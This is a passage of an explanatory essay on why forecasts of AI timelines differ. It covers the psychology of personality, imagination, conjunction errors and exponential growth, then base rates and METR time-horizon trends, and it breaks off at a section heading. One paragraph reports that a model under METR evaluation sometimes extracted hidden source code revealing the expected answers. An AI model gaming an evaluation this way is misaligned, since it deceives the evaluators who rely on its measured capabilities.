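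If openness made people, forecasters included, take every dramatic future seriously, good or bad, it should raise both their hopes and their fears. A single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, such as the one Stein and colleagues used, could miss this because the two effects would cancel out. Questionnaires that score hopes and fears separately could detect it, and when they were used in China and Japan, open people had fewer complaints about AI. However, the questions mostly concern AI in ordinary life, and someone who is relaxed about chatbots can still fear a superintelligence.

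There is less evidence about the other traits. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* reports on 639 people, roughly half from the UK and half from Arab countries. Those with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI. Openness mattered more in the British sample and conscientiousness more in the Arab one, but personality had weaker effects overall than the researchers had expected. Findings on conscientiousness, which is supposedly associated with scepticism, are just as mixed elsewhere. More conscientious people were more positive about AI in Japan (0.30) and less positive in China (−0.21), and there was no clear link in the US and Polish samples.

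### Why an attitude is not a forecast

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* measures attitudes rather than forecasts, although "p(doom)" normally means the probability that a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe. According to Hedrih's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), 402 US participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" in June 2023, some of them after talking to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most disagreed with the gloomy statements. Participants who were agreeable, less neurotic, less lonely and more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably.

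How much someone worries about an event depends on how likely they think it is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how prone they are to worry in general. A calm person who gives AI takeover a 20% chance may disagree with the statement, while an anxious person who gives it a 1% chance may agree. The link with neuroticism could come entirely from a general tendency to worry, without any difference in what people expect to happen.

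Approving of AI is different from expecting it to advance quickly. An engineer may love the technology but think AGI is a century away because they know how often the technology fails. Someone else may expect AGI within three years and dread it.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that 1,026 adults answered between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether they expected AI to lead to each of six developments, from medical breakthroughs to superintelligent machines beyond human control. For each development they expected, they chose how soon it would happen, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The researchers also classified respondents as optimists, ambivalents or sceptics according to which good and bad developments they expected.

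Education was the strongest predictor of group membership. People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic. But among people who expected a given development, education was not significantly correlated with the date they gave. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were also much more likely to be optimists than sceptics, yet they gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14).

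In the Swedish survey, respondents who expected mass unemployment early also tended to expect much higher living standards early, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two dates. The correlation was 0.70 between the dates for machines that can do every job and for uncontrollable superintelligence. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI will change things, which applies to both hopeful and frightening developments, though some of the correlation may come from a habit of picking the same part of the scale each time. If openness affects timelines, the effect should appear in this general sense of speed, but the survey had no personality questions that could test this.

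The survey could also have missed weak links with education. Only 28% of respondents thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as humans, so about 270 people gave a date. In a group of that size, a correlation below roughly 0.12 is not statistically significant. The correlations also leave out the people who answered "never", who have the longest timelines.

Research on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism comes closer to forecasting because participants estimate probabilities. Stein and colleagues found that none of these traits predicted general attitudes to AI. In a separate sample of 325 people, however, the traits were associated with the perceived risk of AGI among those who reported some knowledge of machine learning. The measure of risk included the probability that participants gave to scenarios in which an AI deceives people. Those scenarios had no dates,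 so the result is not direct evidence about timelines.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether forecasters who are more open to experience expect AI sooner. The closest analysis, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), uses demographics instead of personality traits. It is a regression on the year to which machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who took it in North America. The regression does not show whether the reason is culture, training or the kind of person who enters the field in each place. Question format again had a large effect, as respondents who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who named probabilities.

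A direct test would need only a short questionnaire but a fairly large sample. If the true correlation were 0.14, as in the US study of attitudes, researchers would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.37, as among the Chinese students, they would need only 55. The project on AI risk had 22 participants, too few to have the same chance of detecting a correlation much weaker than 0.57. LEAP's experts and superforecasters together would be just enough to detect a correlation of 0.14.

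### Do these traits make forecasts more accurate?

Even if open people expect AI sooner, they may be wrong. Research on forecasting accuracy has focused more on actively open-minded thinking than on openness to experience. People who score higher on actively open-minded thinking tend to make modestly more accurate forecasts.

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, ran three studies in which people estimated or predicted uncertain quantities. The amount of information participants could collect beforehand varied. The researchers also measured need for cognition (how much someone enjoys hard thinking), grit and the tendency to hold out for the best option, but only actively open-minded thinking predicted performance. People who scored high on it did better because they collected more information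 before answering.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events, made by 743 participants in a geopolitical tournament over two years. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Actively open-minded thinking had a correlation of about 0.1 with accuracy, compared with a little over 0.2 for a test of abstract reasoning. Open-minded thinking therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and reasoning for about 5%. The participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population, and correlations tend to be weaker among people who are alike.

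Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used two seasons of another geopolitical tournament to compare how well psychological tests and past performance predicted forecasters' accuracy. Among the traits measured before the tournament, intelligence was the consistent predictor. The tests were useful while forecasters had answered few questions, but past accuracy soon became the stronger predictor as results came in.

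These findings do not support either early or late dates for AI. An actively open-minded forecaster should move towards whichever date the evidence supports, and two such forecasters with different evidence may move in opposite directions. Haran, Ritov and Mellers found that open-minded thinkers did better because they gathered more information. The tournaments asked about events at most a year or so away, for which a diligent person could look up polls, official statements and the latest news, but much of the information that would settle a forecast of AGI in 2050 does not exist yet.

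## How does imagining a future change the probability people give it?

Forecasts about AI depend partly on what forecasters can imagine. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events tend to be easy to recall. But a film or a vivid story can raise a forecast by making an outcome easy to picture without making it more likely, and people can underestimate real possibilities that are very hard to picture. The main experiments on this effect are about elections, sport, illness and international politics, so their results may not fully apply to AI timelines.

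### Picturing an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. As Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*, the students knew the exercise was hypothetical, so they learned nothing about the candidates from it.

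In Carroll's other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

Other researchers have since found the effect with sports results, theories about society and people's own performance on future tests. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) traces this research back to a 1977 experiment in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later do something, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. Participants then thought that event was more likely. In another experiment, the extra confidence lasted at least a week. Few of these studies repeated Carroll's procedure exactly,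 but they found the basic effect across so many topics that it is fairly well established. Its size among professional forecasters is much less certain.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argues that people who imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. As they do, they look for evidence that fits the assumption and neglect the alternatives. On this account, spending a month writing about either an AI takeover in 2030 or a stall in AI progress should make the writer more confident in that scenario, so the effect doesn't favour early dates over late ones.

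A simple remedy is to imagine another outcome as well. Hirt and Markman asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, because participants then began to think of further possibilities by themselves. This worked only if the second outcome was plausible.

### Detailed scenarios can seem likelier than their parts

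Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it cannot be more probable than a flood from any cause. Judging the combination to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction error.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The table shows the average answers to this question and two others. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of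 a few very high estimates.

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet suspension: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic price rise and 30% fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing such a flood: 3.1% |

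One can reasonably object to calling these answers an error. Each person saw only one version of a question, and the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that they would otherwise have missed. They could then sensibly give a higher probability than the other group. On this view, nobody broke a rule of logic, and the forecasters who answered 0.14% gave too low a probability because they didn't think of that route.

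Other experiments avoid this objection by showing people both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man selected at random from a health survey, and 58% of them thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the statement about age referred to a different, unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the same error. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the combination convincing.

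Some psychologists respond that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, so respondents may not be judging probability. The wording of the question does affect the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question asked about numbers out of 100 men. Many later experiments have reproduced the conjunction error, although psychologists still argue about its cause.

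The conjunction fallacy matters for AI because some of the best-known forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, are stories. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but a reader who finds every step convincing may feel that it is closer to 80%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, warns in *Conjunction Fallacy* that extra details can make a futurist's prediction more believable even though they always make it less probable.

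However, the 33% is only the probability of that particular story. AGI could arrive by another route, so its overall probability may be higher. Many things could also delay it, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios tend to hide this. A plan made of likely steps seems more likely to succeed than to fail, even when the odds are equal, because each of the many mishaps that could stop it is unlikely on its own. They think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but can be very misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

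### Splitting an event into cases raises its total

Tversky and Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to support theory, people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

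P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a possible future, A, into specific cases usually increases the support people find for it, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had forgotten and draws their attention to the rest. The judged probability of A falls if the alternative, B, is split instead.

Suppose Hana is considering whether AGI will arrive by 2040. She assigns a support of 4 to "AGI by 2040" and 6 to "no AGI by 2040", which gives AGI a 40% chance. A colleague then asks her separately about three routes by which AGI could first arrive by then.

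- Larger versions of today's models have a support of 3. The alternative, "anything else", has no details and still has a support of 6. The judged probability is 3/9, or 33%.
- A new training method has a support of 2, which gives 2/8, or 25%.
- A simulation of the human brain has a support of 1, which gives 1/7, or 14%.

Hana's probabilities for the three routes add up to about 73%, although she gave only 40% to AGI by any route. Each separate question described one route and left everything else vague. The colleague could also have lowered the original answer by listing possible causes of delay, such as war, regulation and a shortage of chips. If the list doubled the support for "no AGI by 2040" to 12, Hana's probability for AGI would fall to 4/16, or 25%.

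In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. The separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern when they asked experts a question that closely resembles one about AI timelines. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each physician to judge the probability of one possible outcome.

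| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

These outcomes cover every possibility and cannot occur together, so their probabilities should total 100%. When only two outcomes were possible, the estimates came close to that total. Medical students gave the same patient an average 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay or a 21% chance of dying during it, a total of 99%. People give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever a question asks about.

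Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% does not solve this. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford and told them that she had only one condition. Some physicians saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list cut the probability of gastroenteritis, one of the two diagnoses that both groups saw, from 31% to 16%.

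Many experiments have found the effect of splitting, but it is sometimes reversed. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. People found the longer description harder to understand and treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

Support theory offers one explanation for the gap of decades between answers to the tasks and occupations questions in the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered specific jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind. The questions differed in other ways too, so the surveys are not a clean test of the theory.

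### When experts imagine too many futures

If people neglect possibilities they have not pictured, imagining more of them should improve their forecasts. Scenario consultants help businesses do this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the approach on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock had already divided the experts by how they reasoned. "Hedgehogs" explained events with one big theory and defended it firmly, while "foxes" drew on many ideas, criticised their own views and tolerated contradictions. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, and their style resembles actively open-minded thinking.

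In the scenario exercises, the experts imagined ways Canada might break up and paths the Japanese economy might take. The Canadian scenarios became increasingly specific, with Quebec seceding, the rest of the country then fragmenting, and Alberta considering a closer relationship with the United States (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible Canadian futures added up to 158%.

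LeCompte reports in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and greater when scenarios were more detailed. Experts on the subject inflated their probabilities more than people from other fields, and foxes more than hedgehogs. Foxes with expert knowledge were therefore the most affected, probably because they could fill in the details and were willing to take each story seriously. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that did not fit their theory.

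When Tetlock pointed out that the totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. The foxes' correction can leave a forecast inflated. In an invented example, an expert initially gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, the figures are 70% for staying together and 88% for all the forms of break-up combined, which makes 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but it gives break-up a 56% chance, more than twice the original figure.

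The exercise also seems to have made foxes less accurate. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a commentary on the book, states that foxes' scores fell while hedgehogs' scores did not change. The participants had raised their probabilities for several events that never happened.

The evidence on accuracy is limited, because it comes from only two subjects and Canada did not break up. A method that raises the probability of dramatic change will look inaccurate whenever little changes. If Canada had split, the same inflation could have improved the foxes' scores. The impossible totals are a clearer failure, since no outcome could make them right. Nobody seems to have repeated these exercises with AI timelines, and dramatic change may be much more common in AI than in the borders of a stable country.

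Tetlock's results appear to conflict with those of Hirt and Markman, who found that imagining alternatives reduced bias. The number of stories and the way people answered may explain the difference. Hirt and Markman's participants explained at most two outcomes and then judged which way things would go, so they could not rate one outcome as more likely without rating another as less likely. Tetlock's experts could raise the probability of every story at once.

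Imagining futures helps forecasters notice possibilities, but it does not help them judge how likely each one is. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at "imagining possible futures" but not very good at forecasting. Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* describes a proposal to combine the two skills, using scenarios to lay out a range of futures and regular probability forecasts to track which of them is becoming more likely.

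### Outcomes that are hard to picture

Trying and failing to picture an event can make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012, reprinted from 1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, using an invented disease supposedly spreading on a university campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Students who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about them.

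A well-known memory experiment supports this interpretation. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, as Kitzmann and Mistele describe, asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of assertiveness but rated themselves less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples had been difficult. A forecaster who struggles to picture a world run largely by machines may likewise mistake that difficulty for evidence that such a world is unlikely.

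#### Exponential growth

Some futures are hard to picture because the quantities involved grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first few values of a rapidly growing series, such as a pollution index, and asked them to continue it without calculating. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

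Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and six months ago the limit was half an hour. If the limit keeps doubling every six months, it will double ten times in five years and reach 1,024 hours. Someone who instead adds the latest gain of half an hour every six months will expect only six hours. That person would also expect the limit to take 99 years to reach 100 hours, compared with about 3.3 years if it keeps doubling.

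Exponential growth bias is one of the better-replicated findings in this area. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast tested it with real events in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). In late March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading quickly in the United States, participants there tended to think of its growth as linear. Unlike in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 study, instructions to avoid the mistake raised participants' estimates, so the bias may be easier to correct than the earlier results suggested.

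LEAP's forecasts of software task lengths resemble what this bias would produce. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year and to reach eight hours in 2030. That increase is about one and a quarter doublings, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. METR reported in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete half of the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 3.4 to eight hours in under nine months.

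This does not prove that the experts made a mistake. Laboratory participants were supposed to continue the series, whereas a forecaster may have good reasons to expect AI progress to slow. The two figures are also medians of answers to separate questions. To find out whether the bias affects AI timelines, researchers would need to ask forecasters what growth rate they expect and check whether their dates match that rate.

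#### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways forecasters wrongly rule out a technology. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include scientists who dismissed aircraft and space travel when known physics already allowed both. In a "failure of imagination", the decisive fact is still unknown. Ernest Rutherford, whose research helped reveal the structure of the atom, dismissed useful atomic energy because nobody then knew of a suitable chain reaction.

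Someone who accepts that a trend will continue but refuses to believe the resulting date is showing what Clarke called a failure of nerve. Better reasoning could correct this, but it could not have given Rutherford knowledge of a discovery that nobody had made yet. Clarke's examples do not show how common these failures are, because he chose sceptics who turned out to be wrong. A fair test would also count the sceptics who were right.

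### Is strangeness evidence against a prediction?

Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for rejecting a claim because it sounds strange. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), he argues that people find a future absurd when it does not resemble what they are used to, although history has often produced things that earlier generations would have found absurd. Whether a machine could outthink its designers depends on how intelligence and computers work, not on whether the idea sounds like science fiction.

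A strong defence of the heuristic is that most strange predictions are wrong. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) account of a talk by Tetlock observes that bold forecasting also produces many wrong predictions, such as a global depression or a Dow Jones index of 36,000. LeCompte's review reports that Tetlock's experts generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Hedgehogs made more extreme predictions, but their errors outweighed any reasonable bonus for the ones that came true. A forecaster with limited time cannot investigate every strange claim and will usually be right to ignore such claims.

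Strangeness is weaker evidence against a prediction when true predictions often sound strange too. Imagine 1,000 predictions about the next five years, of which 200 will come true. Suppose that 10% of the true ones sound strange, compared with 50% of the false ones. Then 20 true predictions and 400 false ones sound strange, so learning that a prediction sounds strange should lower its probability from 20% to about 5%.

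Over fifty years, many more of the predictions that come true would sound strange today. If 40% of them did and everything else stayed the same, there would be 80 strange true predictions and 400 strange false ones. About 17% of strange predictions would then come true, only slightly below the 20% for all predictions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the absurdity heuristic works better for next year than for the distant future. The heuristic's defenders are still right that most strange predictions are false, since five out of six are false even in the fifty-year example. Specific evidence can outweigh this low starting probability, and people who disagree about AGI often disagree about whether such evidence exists.

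Psychologists have not measured the absurdity heuristic as directly as the conjunction error or exponential growth bias. It is a plausible description of how people reason, supported indirectly by experiments such as the one with the invented disease.

### Near and far thinking

Distance in time may also affect how people imagine AI. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely. Something can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because it is unlikely. Someone moving house next week thinks about boxes and a van, while someone planning to move in ten years thinks about a better life.

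The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes between "near" and "far" modes of thinking. He argues that people consider the distant future in far mode, which makes them rely on simple theories and moral ideals and pay little attention to practical detail. A person in far mode might think of AGI as salvation or doom, but in near mode would ask who will install the system and pay for the electricity.

Some evidence suggests that how abstractly people think about an event affects the probability they give it, but not always in the same direction. In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009), Cheryl Wakslak and Trope found that people in an abstract frame of mind judged events to be less likely than people in a concrete one did. This fits support theory, since a concrete description supplies details that an abstract one leaves out. But in *Predicting the Near and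 Distant Future* (2006), Shiri Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope found that people could be more confident about distant events when they based their predictions on a general theory. Thinking about AGI abstractly could therefore lower the probability someone gives it if they have only a vague idea of it, and raise it if they have a simple theory that predicts it.

The research behind these findings is weaker than it once appeared. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found a medium-sized link between psychological distance and abstract thinking. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and stated their conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals That Evidence for and Size of Construal Level Theory Effects Is Substantially Overestimated*.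 The experiments on probability also did not ask anyone to forecast a technology. Psychological distance is therefore a much less secure explanation for differences in AI timelines than the conjunction error or exponential growth bias.

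## Which past cases and trends should a forecast of something unprecedented start from?

AGI has never existed, so forecasters can't predict it from how often it has arrived before. They have to start from something else, such as the record of other ambitious research projects, a measured trend in AI's abilities, or a model of what it takes to build AGI. Two careful forecasters who know the same facts can reach dates decades apart because they chose different starting points, even if neither makes a mistake.

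### Base rates from a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares an event to, and the base rate is how often the event happened within that class. An engineer who wants to know how long a bridge will take to build can look at how long similar bridges took. A major advantage of this approach for AGI is that it needs no theory of how AGI would work. It also protects against persuasive stories. People who run an ambitious project usually have good reasons to think it will go better than most, but people who ran similar projects in the past usually had good reasons to think so too.

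The obvious record for AGI contains only failures. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an estimate even then. It starts by treating every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who had seen the sun rise on each of three days would give it a 4/5 chance of rising on the fourth. Dividing successes by attempts would instead give a 100% chance.

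Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule of succession to AGI by treating each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as a failed attempt. This gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought the figure too high, because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises to 99%.

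To fix this, Davidson chose a more sensible probability for the first year, using common sense and the history of technology, and then lowered it to account for the years of failure. The result is a "semi-informative prior". A prior is what someone believes before looking at the more specific evidence.

The calculation is short. Let N be the reciprocal of the first-year probability plus the number of failed years. The chance of success next year is 1/N. If next year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/(N + 1), and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is:

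(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + 8)/(N + 9) = (N − 1)/(N + 9)

Multiplying the ten yearly chances of failure cancels most terms, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/(N + 9), where 1/N is the chance in the first of those ten years. There had been 70 failed years by 2026. If the chance of success was 1/50 in the first of those 70 years, N is 50 + 70 = 120, and the chance of success within ten years is 10/129, or about 8%.

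| First-year probability | N after 70 failures | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 72 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 120 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 170 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 370 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,070 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The 70 years of failure to build AGI matter much more to some forecasters than to others. Someone who started with an annual chance of 50% has cut it to 1.4%, while someone who started at 0.33% has only moved to 0.27%, because a person who expected to wait for centuries is not surprised by 70 years without success. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Forecasters who use this method can reach a very low forecast only if they believe AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

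Almost everything therefore depends on the first-year probability, and Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down.

| Reference class | First-year probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
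| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson listed 11 successes in the class of feasible technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. The class of transformative technologies contains perhaps two events. The technologies under development in 2020 serve as a check, because a first-year probability that seems reasonable for AGI is suspect if it also implies many other world-changing inventions each decade. The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a first-year probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

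The forecast also depends on whether an attempt is defined as a calendar year, a researcher-year or an increase in computing power, because the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly. Suppose the computing power behind the largest AI systems has doubled 30 times and will double another 15 times in the next decade. Someone who counts doublings will expect half as many attempts in that decade as in AI's history so far, while someone who counts years will expect only a seventh as many. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. A weighted combination gave 8%, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

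The most serious objection is that the method ignores the best evidence. Davidson describes the question as what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had since learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not exist yet. Such a person would not know whether the best AI system in 2026 could write a program or barely play draughts. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, several times what a first-year probability of 1/300 would imply, so even the more cautious forecasters evidently use more than the base rate.

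Forecasters can also argue endlessly about which reference class is right, a dispute sometimes called "reference class tennis". A sceptic can compare predictions of AGI to past predictions of the end of the world, almost all of which failed, and an enthusiast can compare AGI to powered flight. Each comparison is partly apt, and the historical record alone doesn't show which similarity matters.

### Continuing a measured trend

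Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured past rate of change, and it uses the evidence that Davidson's method leaves out. The forecaster needs a measure of what AI can do, several years of data, and a reason to think the measure matters, but doesn't need to know why the trend exists. Anyone who expects the trend to bend has to explain when and why. That is difficult because every exponential trend ends eventually, but most predictions of the end come too early or too late.

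AI forecasters use the trend in METR's time horizon more than any other. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time skilled professionals need for a task. The horizon is the task length, measured in professionals' time, at which the predicted chance equals the chosen success rate.

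Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Reaching eight hours would take 1.37 doublings. The long-run doubling time is seven months, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it may have shortened to four months in 2024. Both doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

- With a doubling time of four months, AI reaches eight hours after 1.37 × 4 = 5.5 months, in late October 2026.
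- With a doubling time of seven months, it takes 1.37 × 7 = 9.6 months, until late February 2027.

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Panelists who answered before METR published the measurement on May 8 had seen a record of only 1.5 hours. But that difference is one doubling, which takes four to seven months, so it explains little of the gap between the panel and the trend.

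#### What happened after May

METR's own list had no newer 80% figure by early September 2026, partly because the best models had become too capable for the test. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At four months per doubling, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

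The best estimate of the 80% horizon after May is an indirect one cited in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It converts models' scores on other benchmarks into METR's units and puts the record at 26.7 hours on September 1. If that is right, AI passed eight hours before either extrapolated date, so the forecast based on a four-month doubling time was the closest and the experts' forecast of 2030 was the furthest off. The estimate is probably too high, because it implies more than three doublings in under four months, but even a third of that figure would be almost nine hours.

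Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure to dispute it. Internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI imply 80% horizons shorter by factors of 133 and 177, or about 12 and 9 minutes. From 12 minutes, AI needs 5.3 more doublings to reach eight hours. Counting from autumn 2026, that would take until mid-2028 at four months per doubling and until late 2029 at seven, and Naam argues that the real-world horizon has been growing more slowly than METR's. One possible reply is that some office tasks are impossible as stated. If more than a fifth of them are, no model could reach 80% on any length of task, however capable it became.

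The LEAP question was about METR's series, whose tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A task at work, by contrast, depends on earlier conversations and on knowing the project. METR's series measures what AI could do under good conditions, and the companies' data measure what it contributes to an ordinary working day, so forecasters will prefer one or the other depending on which they care about.

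#### Which part of the trend to continue

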